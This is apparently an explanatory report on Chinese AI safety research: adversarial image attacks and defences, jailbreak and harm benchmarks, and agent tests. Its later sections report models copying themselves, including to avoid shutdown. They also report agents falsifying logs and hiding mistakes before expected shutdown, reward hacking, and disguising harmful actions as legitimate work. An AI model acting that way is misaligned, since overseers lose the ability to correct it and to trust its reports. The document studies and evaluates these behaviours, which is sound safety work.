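Contest entrants submitted programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 new, secret photographs. In the final round, 91 programs tried to cause any wrong label, 65 tried to cause a particular wrong label, and 107 classifiers tried to resist. The organisers ran every attack against every defence, limiting changes to each pixel value to 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. Attackers had to treat the defences as unknown, so the contest rewarded altered images that could fool classifiers they weren't designed against.

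The Tsinghua team, TSAIL, won all three tracks. Its momentum program caused wrong labels in 78.2 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 77.7 per cent for the runner-up, Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile in Sweden, and 34.6 per cent for the organisers' single-step program. The lead over Huang depended on scoring by averages. Against the defence that resisted it best, the Tsinghua program succeeded 13.6 per cent of the time, while Huang's worst result was 34.1 per cent.

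The contest independently tested the Chinese method on images its inventors had never seen. The organisers' report includes the Tsinghua team's account of its programs, alongside accounts by entrants from Johns Hopkins, Yale and several companies. The team also published its code, so American readers had the method, the software and an outside score within months.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) improved the method by randomly resizing and padding the picture during the search, which raised the average success rate against the contest's top defences and the organisers' baselines from 66.4 to 73.0 per cent. Researchers still use momentum as a starting point. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) tests its refinement by adding it to the 2017 method and to several methods derived from that one.

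### A winning defence that failed

The Tsinghua team's defence put a denoiser, a small neural network that cleans up a picture, in front of an ordinary classifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels. It removed much of the alteration but hardly helped in the hardest tests. With a limit of 16, accuracy on pictures built against the classifier was 13.8 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent with no defence. Each layer of the classifier amplified the remaining alteration.

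The team then trained the denoiser with a different goal, which was to make the classifier's final layers respond to the cleaned picture as they did to the original, even if the pixels differed. On adversarial pictures made using a model not seen in training, with the same limit on pixel changes, accuracy rose from 41.0 to 72.2 per cent. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by only half a point, to 76.2 per cent. Training used 30,000 original photographs, while the rival approach, a form of adversarial training, used 1.2 million and reached 62.0 per cent on the same adversarial pictures.

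In the contest, a version with four classifiers averaged 95.3 per cent accuracy across all the attacks, ahead of the runner-up's 92.4 per cent. However, one attack cut the winner's accuracy to 11.8 per cent. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6 per cent, came 24th.

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini's *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* tested the denoiser with the code and trained models that the Tsinghua team had published. A standard search run through the denoiser and the classifier together reduced accuracy to zero with a limit of 4, a quarter of the largest limit in the team's own tests. Liao and colleagues had reported 69.2 per cent accuracy with a limit of 16 in what they called a white-box test, meaning one in which the tester has the model's parameters. But they had built the test pictures against the classifier alone, as if the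 tester did not know about the denoiser, and they acknowledged this in a footnote.

Liao and colleagues thought that outsiders would rarely have a real system's parameters, so resistance to inputs that carry over from other models was more useful than resistance to attackers who have the parameters. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious opponent would consider that a defence might be in place. In their experience, defences that fail when the tester has the parameters also tend to fail when the tester lacks them. The contest results partly support both sides. The denoiser did very well on average against programs written for unknown targets, but the 11.8 per cent result shows that at least one such program got through.

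An American engineer who adopted the denoiser in January 2018 because of its contest score would have had far less protection than she thought. Because the code was public, others were able to discover the weakness about four months after the paper appeared.

### Training on generated images

Standard tests have since made results easier to compare. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a combination of four attacks with no settings to tune. Researchers therefore have less room to choose a weak test for their own model.

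The leading Chinese result of 2023 came from adding training images. Adversarially trained models tend to overfit, improving on images they have seen while getting worse on new ones. More training images help, and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can supply them. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a newer diffusion model would help more, even though people could not see any difference between its images and an older model's.

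The researchers kept an existing training procedure, TRADES, almost unchanged but used different training pictures. TRADES balances a model's accuracy on clean pictures against the stability of its answers when the pictures change. For smaller runs, the researchers generated 5 million pictures, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the highest-scoring fifth in each category. For larger runs, they used up to 50 million generated pictures without selection, and each training batch contained one real picture for every four generated ones. The number of training steps per pass stayed the same, so the gain did not come from longer passes.

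The largest model reached 93.25 per cent clean accuracy and 70.69 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. The previous best model trained without extra real photographs reached 88.74 and 66.11 per cent. A smaller model trained on 1 million of the new generated images reached 63.35 per cent robust accuracy, almost the same as the 63.38 per cent an earlier team got with 100 million of the old ones. Five repeat runs of the smaller model varied by about a tenth of a percentage point.

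At these rates, the large adversarially trained model makes fewer mistakes than an ordinary model only if more than about 9 per cent of pictures are altered. This assumes that the ordinary model gets every clean picture right and every altered one wrong.

This result is hard to assign to one country. Zekai Wang and Weiwei Liu were at Wuhan University, but the other four authors worked at Sea AI Lab, the research arm of a Singaporean company, where Wang was an intern. One of them, Tianyu Pang, had been on the Tsinghua team in 2017. The training procedure came from DeepMind and the new image generator from Nvidia. The researchers showed that the procedure and the generator worked unusually well together, and they released their code.

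### The best results since

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, set the CIFAR-10 record with 74 per cent robust accuracy. They measured how robust accuracy depends on model size, the number of training pictures and the quality of generated pictures, and found that earlier leading models had used more computing power than their results required.

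*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a slightly higher figure from Jinan University in Guangzhou. They replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate, and trained it on the pictures Wang and colleagues had generated. It reached 95.76 per cent clean and 74.97 per cent robust accuracy.

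A separate test of the Jinan recipe shows how much the generated pictures contribute. A smaller model trained on real pictures alone kept 56.9 per cent accuracy under a quicker test than AutoAttack. With nine generated pictures for every real one, it kept 73.8 per cent. Longer training also raised the large model's score, from 72.17 per cent after 2,000 passes through the data to 74.97 per cent after 10,000.

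| Result | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best before 2023 | 66.6% | 36.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, Wuhan University and Sea AI Lab | 70.7% | 42.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, Lawrence Livermore | 74% | none listed |
| Wu and colleagues, Jinan University | 75.0% | 44.1% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures in 100 categories, and every figure uses the 8/255 limit.

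The Jinan figures are self-reported. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) listed the Livermore model as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, and the 2023 model from Wuhan and Singapore as fifth there and first for CIFAR-100. The Jinan model's reported scores would place it above both, so the ranking apparently did not include it. *MeanSparse* (2024) also claims to raise the best RobustBench scores, by adding a filter to models that have already been trained.

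An American laboratory therefore has the top listed result on CIFAR-10, while a Chinese university has the highest of these reported figures by about one point. Neither side has a large lead, and there may be little room left for improvement. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent, and they estimate that people would do about as well on the altered pictures. At this limit, some alterations change a picture so much that it no longer matches its label.

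### Chatbots and cars

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. Concordia AI lists a study in which the Tsinghua group behind the 2017 entries and the Chinese company RealAI used altered images to test Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Google and OpenAI had not released the models' parameters, so outside testers could not compute gradients directly and had to rely on images made to fool other models or on repeated queries. Answers in words are also harder to score than a classifier's labels, because a description can be partly right. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models, so the study's method is now more useful than its scores.

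Image classification tests do not cover all the problems that cars and robots raise. Liao and colleagues cited autonomous driving as one reason for a defence like theirs, but they tested it only on ImageNet photographs. A car's software has to find objects as well as name them, and it has to process each object in many successive frames from changing angles. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have built separate benchmarks for self-driving vehicles, printed patches, and common kinds of image damage. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking does not measure performance on any of these benchmarks.

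### From small photographs to military sensors

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the dataset, even among ordinary photographs. With the 8/255 limit and the same smaller network, Wang and colleagues got 67.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, 38.8 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 31.3 per cent on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories. The ranking of methods was more consistent, since their recipe beat its predecessors on every dataset they tried. These datasets all contain visible-light photographs, so the ranking is weaker evidence about infrared or radar.

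The 8/255 limit may not fit attacks in the physical world, because it describes someone who can edit the digital file and change every pixel a little. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish this from physical tampering, which allows less precise control because the camera's angle, the distance and the light all affect what reaches the model. But a printed patch can change a small area as much as its maker likes, and adversarial training against small changes everywhere may give little protection against it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that leading models remain vulnerable to simple shifts and rotations, which a camera on a moving drone produces constantly. *Auto-ART* (2026), which uses ten RobustBench models, including the one from Wuhan and Singapore, recommends testing each model under several kinds of limit because testing under only one can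 hide failures.

The benefit of generated training images also depends on the data used to train the generator. On TinyImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.6 per cent without generated images. Wang and colleagues raised it to only 23.4 per cent with a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, but to 31.3 per cent with one trained on the much larger ImageNet. An army with a few thousand labelled infrared images is closer to the 23.4 per cent case. It could still use the Chinese method, but would probably need a large collection of its own images to get most of the benefit.

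The momentum method is easier to adapt because it needs only a model and some pictures. It also suits a common military situation, in which an opponent cannot see inside a classified recogniser and has to work from similar models. This no longer holds if the opponent captures the equipment or a contractor built the recogniser from an open-weight model. Testers should then give themselves full access to the recogniser, as Athalye and Carlini did with the denoiser.

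## Safety tests of language models by Chinese universities and institutes

A safety benchmark is a fixed procedure for deciding, thousands of times, whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. A program can check an image classifier's answer against a label, but a chatbot answers a question about poisons with a paragraph of text, and someone has to decide whether that paragraph is harmful.

Researchers who build a safety test first list categories of harm, such as fraud or hate speech, to see where a model is weak. For each category they collect prompts, the questions or requests sent to the model. A judge then labels each answer safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or a second language model trained for the job. The score is usually the share of safe answers, though for jailbreak tests it is often the share of attempts that produced a harmful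 answer.

The judge's mistakes affect the score. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are harmful. If the judge catches 90 of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900, it counts 135 harmful answers, and the model scores 86.5 per cent instead of 90.

### Recognising harm

*SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Tsinghua, consists of 11,435 multiple-choice questions with one right answer each, so a short program can mark them without a judge. The questions are in both Chinese and English and cover seven categories: offensiveness, unfairness and bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics and morality, and privacy and property. The group tested 25 models. Random guessing would score 36.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 89 per cent in both languages, while a small early version of Qwen scored 77.4 per cent in Chinese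 and 70.3 per cent in English.

ChatGPT wrote about 3,500 of the questions on request, and people then checked them. About 2,000 came from Chinese exams, including middle-school papers on "morality and law", and the rest came from existing datasets. The group translated everything with Baidu's software because ChatGPT sometimes refused to translate a question or changed an unsafe option into a safe one without flagging the change.

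The group took 100 questions on which GPT-4 agreed with the human answer and found that 97 were correct, so it rechecked only the questions on which GPT-4 disagreed and corrected or removed the faulty ones. The check was therefore more likely to catch faulty questions that lowered GPT-4's score than those that lowered other models' scores. This probably favors GPT-4 a little, though hardly enough to explain its lead of about nine points over the next model.

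A multiple-choice test measures whether a model recognises what is unsafe, but a model may identify a request as illegal and still fulfil it when a user words it cleverly. For this reason, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats SafetyBench as a complement to jailbreak tests. Zhang and colleagues found, however, that models with higher scores also tended to write safer answers. Testers short of time could use the questions to rule out weak models, but they would need another test before trusting a strong one.

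### Harmful questions and a trained judge

*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a project led from Shanghai AI Laboratory, scores each model's written answers to about 21,000 harmful questions. It sorts the questions into six domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories. Every category has at least 200 questions, enough to show a model's weakness in an area such as fraud even when its overall score is high.

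Some of the questions came from existing collections, and a specially retrained version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated others. Three open-weight models then assigned each question to a category, and the team kept an assignment only if all three matched. In a sample, human checkers agreed with 94.3 per cent of the assignments.

The judge is MD-Judge, a language model that Li and colleagues trained from a small open-weight model made by the French company Mistral. It reads the question, the answer and the list of harm categories, and returns a verdict. The team wanted something cheaper than paying human markers or OpenAI for every verdict. They released MD-Judge along with the questions, so a tester can run the whole benchmark on an isolated network.

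Ordinary harmful questions had become too easy by early 2024, when leading models gave safe answers to about 99 per cent of the questions in some older collections. Li and colleagues therefore built a harder set. They started with about 4,000 questions that models often failed to refuse, and applied published jailbreak methods to produce some 240,000 variants. They put each variant to every model in their selection and calculated

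p = number of models that gave an unsafe answer ÷ number of models

If eight of ten models answered a variant harmfully, its p is 0.8. The team kept the 5,000 variants with the highest values, about 2% of the total.

Google's Gemini gave safe answers to only about 20 per cent of this hard set, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did best on both the ordinary and the hard questions. The hard set contains only the variants that the team had already found to work best across models, so Gemini's figure doesn't mean that four in five of all jailbreaks worked on it. The questions are public and later models may have been trained on them, so a high score today is weaker evidence of safety than it would have been in 2024.

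### Labelled answers for training

A group at Peking University built *BeaverTails* (2023) mainly to make models safer, although testers can also use it to train a judge. Human annotators checked a language model's answers to red-teaming questions against 14 categories of harm. An answer counted as safe only if it was harmless in all 14. The annotators then compared answers to the same question, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. The enlarged dataset has 333,963 question-answer pairs with safety labels and 361,903 comparisons.

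The two comparisons matter because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If someone asks how to get into a locked car, refusing is harmless but doesn't help an owner who is locked out, while full instructions would help a thief as well as an owner. An annotator who could give only one overall preference would have to weigh helpfulness against harm, and nobody could later separate the two judgments. The Peking group also trained and released two scoring models, one for usefulness and one for harm, as *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) describes. With both models, a developer can train a chatbot to be as useful as possible while keeping harm below a chosen limit.

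Other Chinese teams soon built on this work. Li and colleagues used a Peking University scoring model to remove questions that weren't really harmful, and trained MD-Judge partly on the university's labelled answers.

| Dataset | Maker | Size | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench | Tsinghua University | 11,435 multiple-choice questions | Testing whether a model recognises the safe option |
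| SALAD-Bench | Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners | About 21,000 questions and 9,000 variants | Testing whether a model writes harmful answers |
| BeaverTails | Peking University | 333,963 labelled answers | Training models and judges |

### Separating out the political questions

Some Chinese tests combine political content and ordinary harms, such as violence or fraud, into one score. Foreign readers need to separate the two before they can use the score.

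SafetyBench needs the least work to adapt for American use. Zhang and colleagues took its seven categories from an earlier Chinese list of eight, leaving out "Sensitive Topics" because the right answer to a political question might differ between Chinese and English contexts. They also removed questions likely to have different answers in different cultures. Even so, several Chinese companies' online models filtered input so strictly that the group could test them only on a separate Chinese set without the most sensitive keywords.

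SALAD-Bench also needs little editing, since its categories are based on lists by Western organisations, including OpenAI and Meta. The state's own tests are harder to use. CAICT, the government think tank that tests companies' models, and the company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1 model. ChinAI reports that 6 per cent of the model's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive categories", which the testers labelled a new type of content security risk. In China such content can include criticism of the government as well as dangerous instructions, so American readers cannot tell how much of the 6 per cent would concern them.

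Political prompts can lower a model's total score substantially. Suppose a test has 800 ordinary prompts and 200 political ones, on which the examiner wants the official view or silence. A model that answers 90 per cent of the ordinary prompts safely and discusses politics freely would score 720 out of 1,000, or 72 per cent. Without the political prompts, it would score 90 per cent. Readers can make this correction only if they have the score for each category.

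An American agency considering using a Chinese open-weight model could still run the political prompts to find out which subjects the model avoids or slants.

### Fudan's self-replication experiment

Question sets test what a model will tell people. Researchers worried about loss of control test what a model can do with access to a computer, and the best-known Chinese experiment of this kind came from Fudan University in December 2024.

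In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They connected each model to software that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results, and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate copy running, without human help. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten.

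Ten trials can show that something can happen, but they are too few to rank the models. Even if both models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in seven.

The team then added two harder scenarios. In one, the system had to detect that it was about to be shut down and copy itself first. In the other, each copy had to make a further copy. Attempts at both sometimes succeeded, and Pan and colleagues warned that such systems might escape human control, take over more computers and "form an AI species" that colludes against people.

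The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because its conditions were easy. The researchers asked for the copying, and nobody was defending the computer. A runaway model would have to get its own parameters out of a company's guarded servers, find machines large enough to run them, and keep the copies going while people tried to delete them. Anyone can also already download Llama or Qwen, so a system that copies one of them adds little danger by itself.

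OpenAI and Google had reported that their own models posed little risk of self-replication, but they had tested the separate skills involved, such as setting up a server, and found the models lacking in planning, creativity and persistence. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the researchers' follow-up, which reports success in 11 of 32 systems, replies that the whole task is the better test. This is a fair objection to the assumption that a model must master every component skill before it can self-replicate, but it doesn't settle how hard the test task should be.

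The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, later tested models with RepliBench, a benchmark of the skills that a model would need to replicate outside a laboratory. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. Fudan's systems managed the installation, probably because copying within a convenient set-up is much easier than moving to an unfamiliar machine and staying there. AISI adds that even a perfect score on its benchmark would not prove that a model could replicate itself in reality, or would try to.

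Even an American laboratory that does not accept the Fudan work's conclusion can learn from it that testers who break a task into parts may miss a simple way to complete the whole. This is a reason to test both the parts and the whole task.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for self-replication as part of a wider programme. The laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a risk framework for advanced models, and in July 2025 the laboratory published its first report applying the framework. The report covered seven areas: cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

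In each area, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it and keep monitoring it. If the model is between the two lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control the release. If it is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

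No model in the first report crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they changed people's opinions effectively. Some reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed study.

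The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas and left the biological and chemical tests and the collusion tests unchanged. In June it was still the newest edition on the project's page, AI45Lab's *Publications*. It covers 13 models, eight from Chinese companies and five from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. DeepSeek is missing from the list, although the text introducing the list names it as one of the model families covered.

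Liu and colleagues tested models' ability to carry out cyber attacks in two ways. The first used capture-the-flag challenges from CyBench, an American benchmark, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Models solved the easy and medium-difficulty challenges quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own errors. The second test used the laboratory's own PACEbench, which has 32 simulated environments where the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. The results cover models available by 31 January 2026, and those on cyber attacks are likely to become outdated fastest.

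Liu and colleagues found that a model's dishonesty spread beyond the subject of the training data when only 1 to 5 per cent of the examples were flawed. A contractor who retrains an open-weight model on 10,000 maintenance reports could therefore introduce the problem with as few as 100 bad ones. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only slightly, but the laboratory describes keeping that share to a minimum as a necessary first step.

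Liu and colleagues let agents build up their own memories and tools as they worked. The agents engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing the task as intended, and they reused unsafe tools. Written reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. In another test, interaction on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not appear to make agents less safe.

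The report also covers remedies. Training against manipulation reduced the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36 per cent without harming their general abilities. Most of the persuasion was between language models, so the figure may not apply to people.

American readers get comparisons of American and Chinese models under identical conditions, and methods they can repeat. The laboratory also builds models, but it has no obvious commercial reason to favour one foreign company over another. Other Chinese institutes are entering the same field. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark for frontier risks, was released on the same day as the Shanghai update. Its authors include Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

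### Concordia AI's risk indices

Concordia AI built its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to run the same tests on many models at regular intervals. Developers who publish safety results choose their own tests, and one-off studies by outsiders do not show change over time. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four areas: cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

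The platform uses existing benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score in every area. Capability means dangerous knowledge or skill, such as exploiting a software flaw, and safety means such things as refusing harmful requests. The risk index rises with capability and falls with safety. A simplified index would be a model's capability multiplied by the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. A model with a capability of 50 that fails to refuse 20 per cent of requests would have an index of 10. If its successor had a capability of 80 and refused equally often, the index would rise by 60 per cent to 16, although the safeguards were no worse.

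*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that in 2025 reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe. The highest risk index reached by any model rose over the year by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for cyber attacks and 17 per cent for chemistry. These record highs can never fall, and they can hide improvement in other models because they reflect only the riskiest one. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, rose early in the year and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

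In one test of resistance to 31 jailbreak methods, with 100 as the safest score, 40 per cent of models scored above 80 and 20 per cent scored below 60. Only the GPT and Claude families scored above 80 every time. Safeguards against biological misuse were weaker. In one test, only 15 per cent of models refused more than four in five harmful biology questions, and 35 per cent refused fewer than one in five. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones except in biology, where they were notably worse.

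Many of these benchmarks are American, including two of the cyber tests, CyBench from Stanford and CyberSecEval from Meta. American testers will find few new questions on the platform, but it can save them the work of running familiar tests on many Chinese models. It also gives them outside scores to compare with those the models' developers report.

Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026, which AI Safety in China announced on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This may be because developers can train a model to refuse a known type of request, whereas honesty and obedience under pressure are harder to specify and test. Concordia launched the second version of its platform at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July. On 12 August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold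 and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

A severalfold rise is far larger than any increase in the first report. Models improved quickly in the first half of 2026, which would raise an index that grows with capability. The new version of the platform is another possible cause, since scores are not comparable if the tests or formula changed. Comparing the same model's index under both versions would show whether the new version contributed to the rise.

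Concordia calls the platform independent, but the organisation works closely with developers and state bodies. A joint team from Concordia and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, wrote guidance on open models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia has also joined the AI safety working group of the standards committee TC260. These ties give it access and expertise, but they are also a reason for foreign readers to check a few of its scores, which they can do themselves for the open-weight models.

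### CAICT's grades

CAICT, the state tester, has more authority over Chinese companies than any university does, but its results are the least useful abroad. In July 2025 it graded the safety of 15 coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine Qwen models from Alibaba and four GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.AI). It rated one model "controllable risk" (its best category), three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. The result still matters to American companies because many programmers use these models, and insecure code is a problem in any country.

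CAICT does not name most of the models in its published results, so buyers can learn about the state of the industry but little about which products to install. Some of the figures also lack a baseline. ChinAI quotes CAICT's finding that harmful output from one 2025 Chinese reasoning model rose 200 per cent under attack, which could mean a rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent or from 20 per cent to 60 per cent.

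In 2025 CAICT published test results on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, and grades for coding models. All 15 models tested for hallucinations produced them more than 10 per cent of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, at first thought that CAICT's safety testing was shrinking because its regular updates seemed to cover only hallucinations, but he corrected himself after finding the coding grades. Concordia AI still judges that the published results for 2025 were narrower than the original plan of 2024.

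On 10 February 2026, CAICT released the second version of its benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control, self-awareness and dangerous misuse, along with tests for particular industries and for agents. The first results, for the first quarter of 2026, are for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse an unsafe or malicious task. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new areas, and CAICT has given no clear date for the rest.

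### Testing agents

Much Chinese research now examines how a model can write harmless text yet take harmful actions. OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China early in 2026, alarmed several government agencies and led researchers to study what happens when a model can send messages, run code and install software. Concordia's database contained more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month, and many more on agents appeared in the first months of 2026.

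A study from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile deliberately put ten models in situations where an agent had to either do something malicious to finish its task or stop. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid their mistakes. Others bent rules to favour the person they worked for. Models that reasoned better were no safer, and tended to break the rules openly and justify it. Because the study tested only these hard cases, its results are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

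Yang Min, a co-author of the self-replication paper, leads a Fudan group that has tried to make such experiments easier to build. A realistic test needs files, databases and simulated colleagues for the agent to deal with. Hand-built environments are reliable but slow to make, while an environment that a language model improvises may contradict itself partway through. The group's system, AutoControl Arena, runs the parts that must stay consistent as computer code and uses a language model for the conversation. In its tests, weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones sometimes disguised harmful actions as legitimate work. This is a problem for testers who rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

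Attacks on agents are also getting better. One automated method of attacking coding agents succeeded 95 per cent of the time across four language models, compared with 11 per cent for a cruder method. Filters that catch openly malicious instructions missed it. A defensive system from Tianjin University detects an incident while the agent is running, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Its reported success rates are above 90 per cent at each stage, on three kinds of agent.

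Shanghai AI Laboratory built AgentDoG, a monitor that reads the record of an agent's actions and explains where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. In the laboratory's own comparison, AgentDoG diagnosed failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Others can repeat the comparison because the laboratory released the monitor in three sizes, along with a test set of 500 agent records that people had checked. The monitors come from the Qwen and Llama model families, and the largest has 8 billion parameters and can run on a single good graphics card. An American tester could run one alongside a military agent and compare its warnings with her own findings.

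AI Safety in China also lists a paper by the National University of Defense Technology on defending models against jailbreaks. The university belongs to the Chinese military, so the paper is not civilian research, but it is as public as the others.

The most immediate benefit to foreigners came from a patch for the OpenClaw agent. Researchers at CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a security flaw in the agent and published both the flaw and the patch, which anyone who runs OpenClaw can apply, including users in the United States.

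## What Chinese companies publish about the safety of their own models

Universities and institutes usually test a model after its developer has released it. The developer can test it earlier and watch how it behaves in training, so foreign readers could learn things from its reports that outsiders cannot find out. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a review of how often Chinese developers release such results. The review covered 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

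SemiAnalysis found a safety result for a specific, named model in 31 of 857 releases, or 3.6 per cent, according to The Indian Express. Only nine of those results were available by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 fit neither group, perhaps because their developers wrote something about safety without reporting a result.

For an American engineer, the nine matter most. If she downloads a new Chinese model in its first week, she will almost always have to test it herself or wait for someone else to do it.

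### What SemiAnalysis counted

According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic account of the review, SemiAnalysis searched technical reports, launch notes and model cards (short documents that developers publish with a model). It counted any figure or substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not general claims that a company had trained or tested a model for safety.

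DeepSeek's public document on how it trains its models describes safety evaluations, red-teaming and internal risk management. In it, DeepSeek also acknowledges that the models can produce false information. An engineer cannot use any of this to decide whether a particular DeepSeek model is safe enough for her purpose.

SemiAnalysis also did not extend a result from one model to its other sizes and versions. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of the largest, it gets credit for one release in eight. This is fair, because a small version can behave quite differently from a large one, but it lowers the percentage. Even if each of the 31 results held for a family of five models, the covered share would be only about 18 per cent (155 ÷ 857). Companies name and divide their releases differently, so SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank them by these percentages.

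The long period also matters because a count that starts in 2021 includes models from before ChatGPT, when fewer people expected a language model to come with a safety report.

The review cannot detect tests that companies keep private. CAICT's grades don't fill this gap because most of them are anonymous, according to ChinAI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, mentions an unverified claim by an anonymous source that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before each release but doesn't disclose the tests.

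SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports with some of their major launches, but their percentage might also be low if every minor version were counted.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade companies from several countries, which allows a partial comparison. In December 2025 no company did better than a C and every Chinese company got a D, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework at the time. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Z.AI and the American company xAI with explaining more than before about how they assess risk. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the three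 failing grades went to DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral. The grades cover company governance and future plans as well as published tests, so they cannot provide the missing American percentage, but they suggest that a company's nationality is a poor guide to how it will behave.

### DeepSeek's jailbreak figures for R1

In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that, by DeepSeek's own figures, jailbreaks worked on the model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

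DeepSeek says it has dealt with the problem by adding a risk-control system outside the model. The system first checks a conversation against a list of keywords, then sends any suspicious exchange to a second language model for evaluation.

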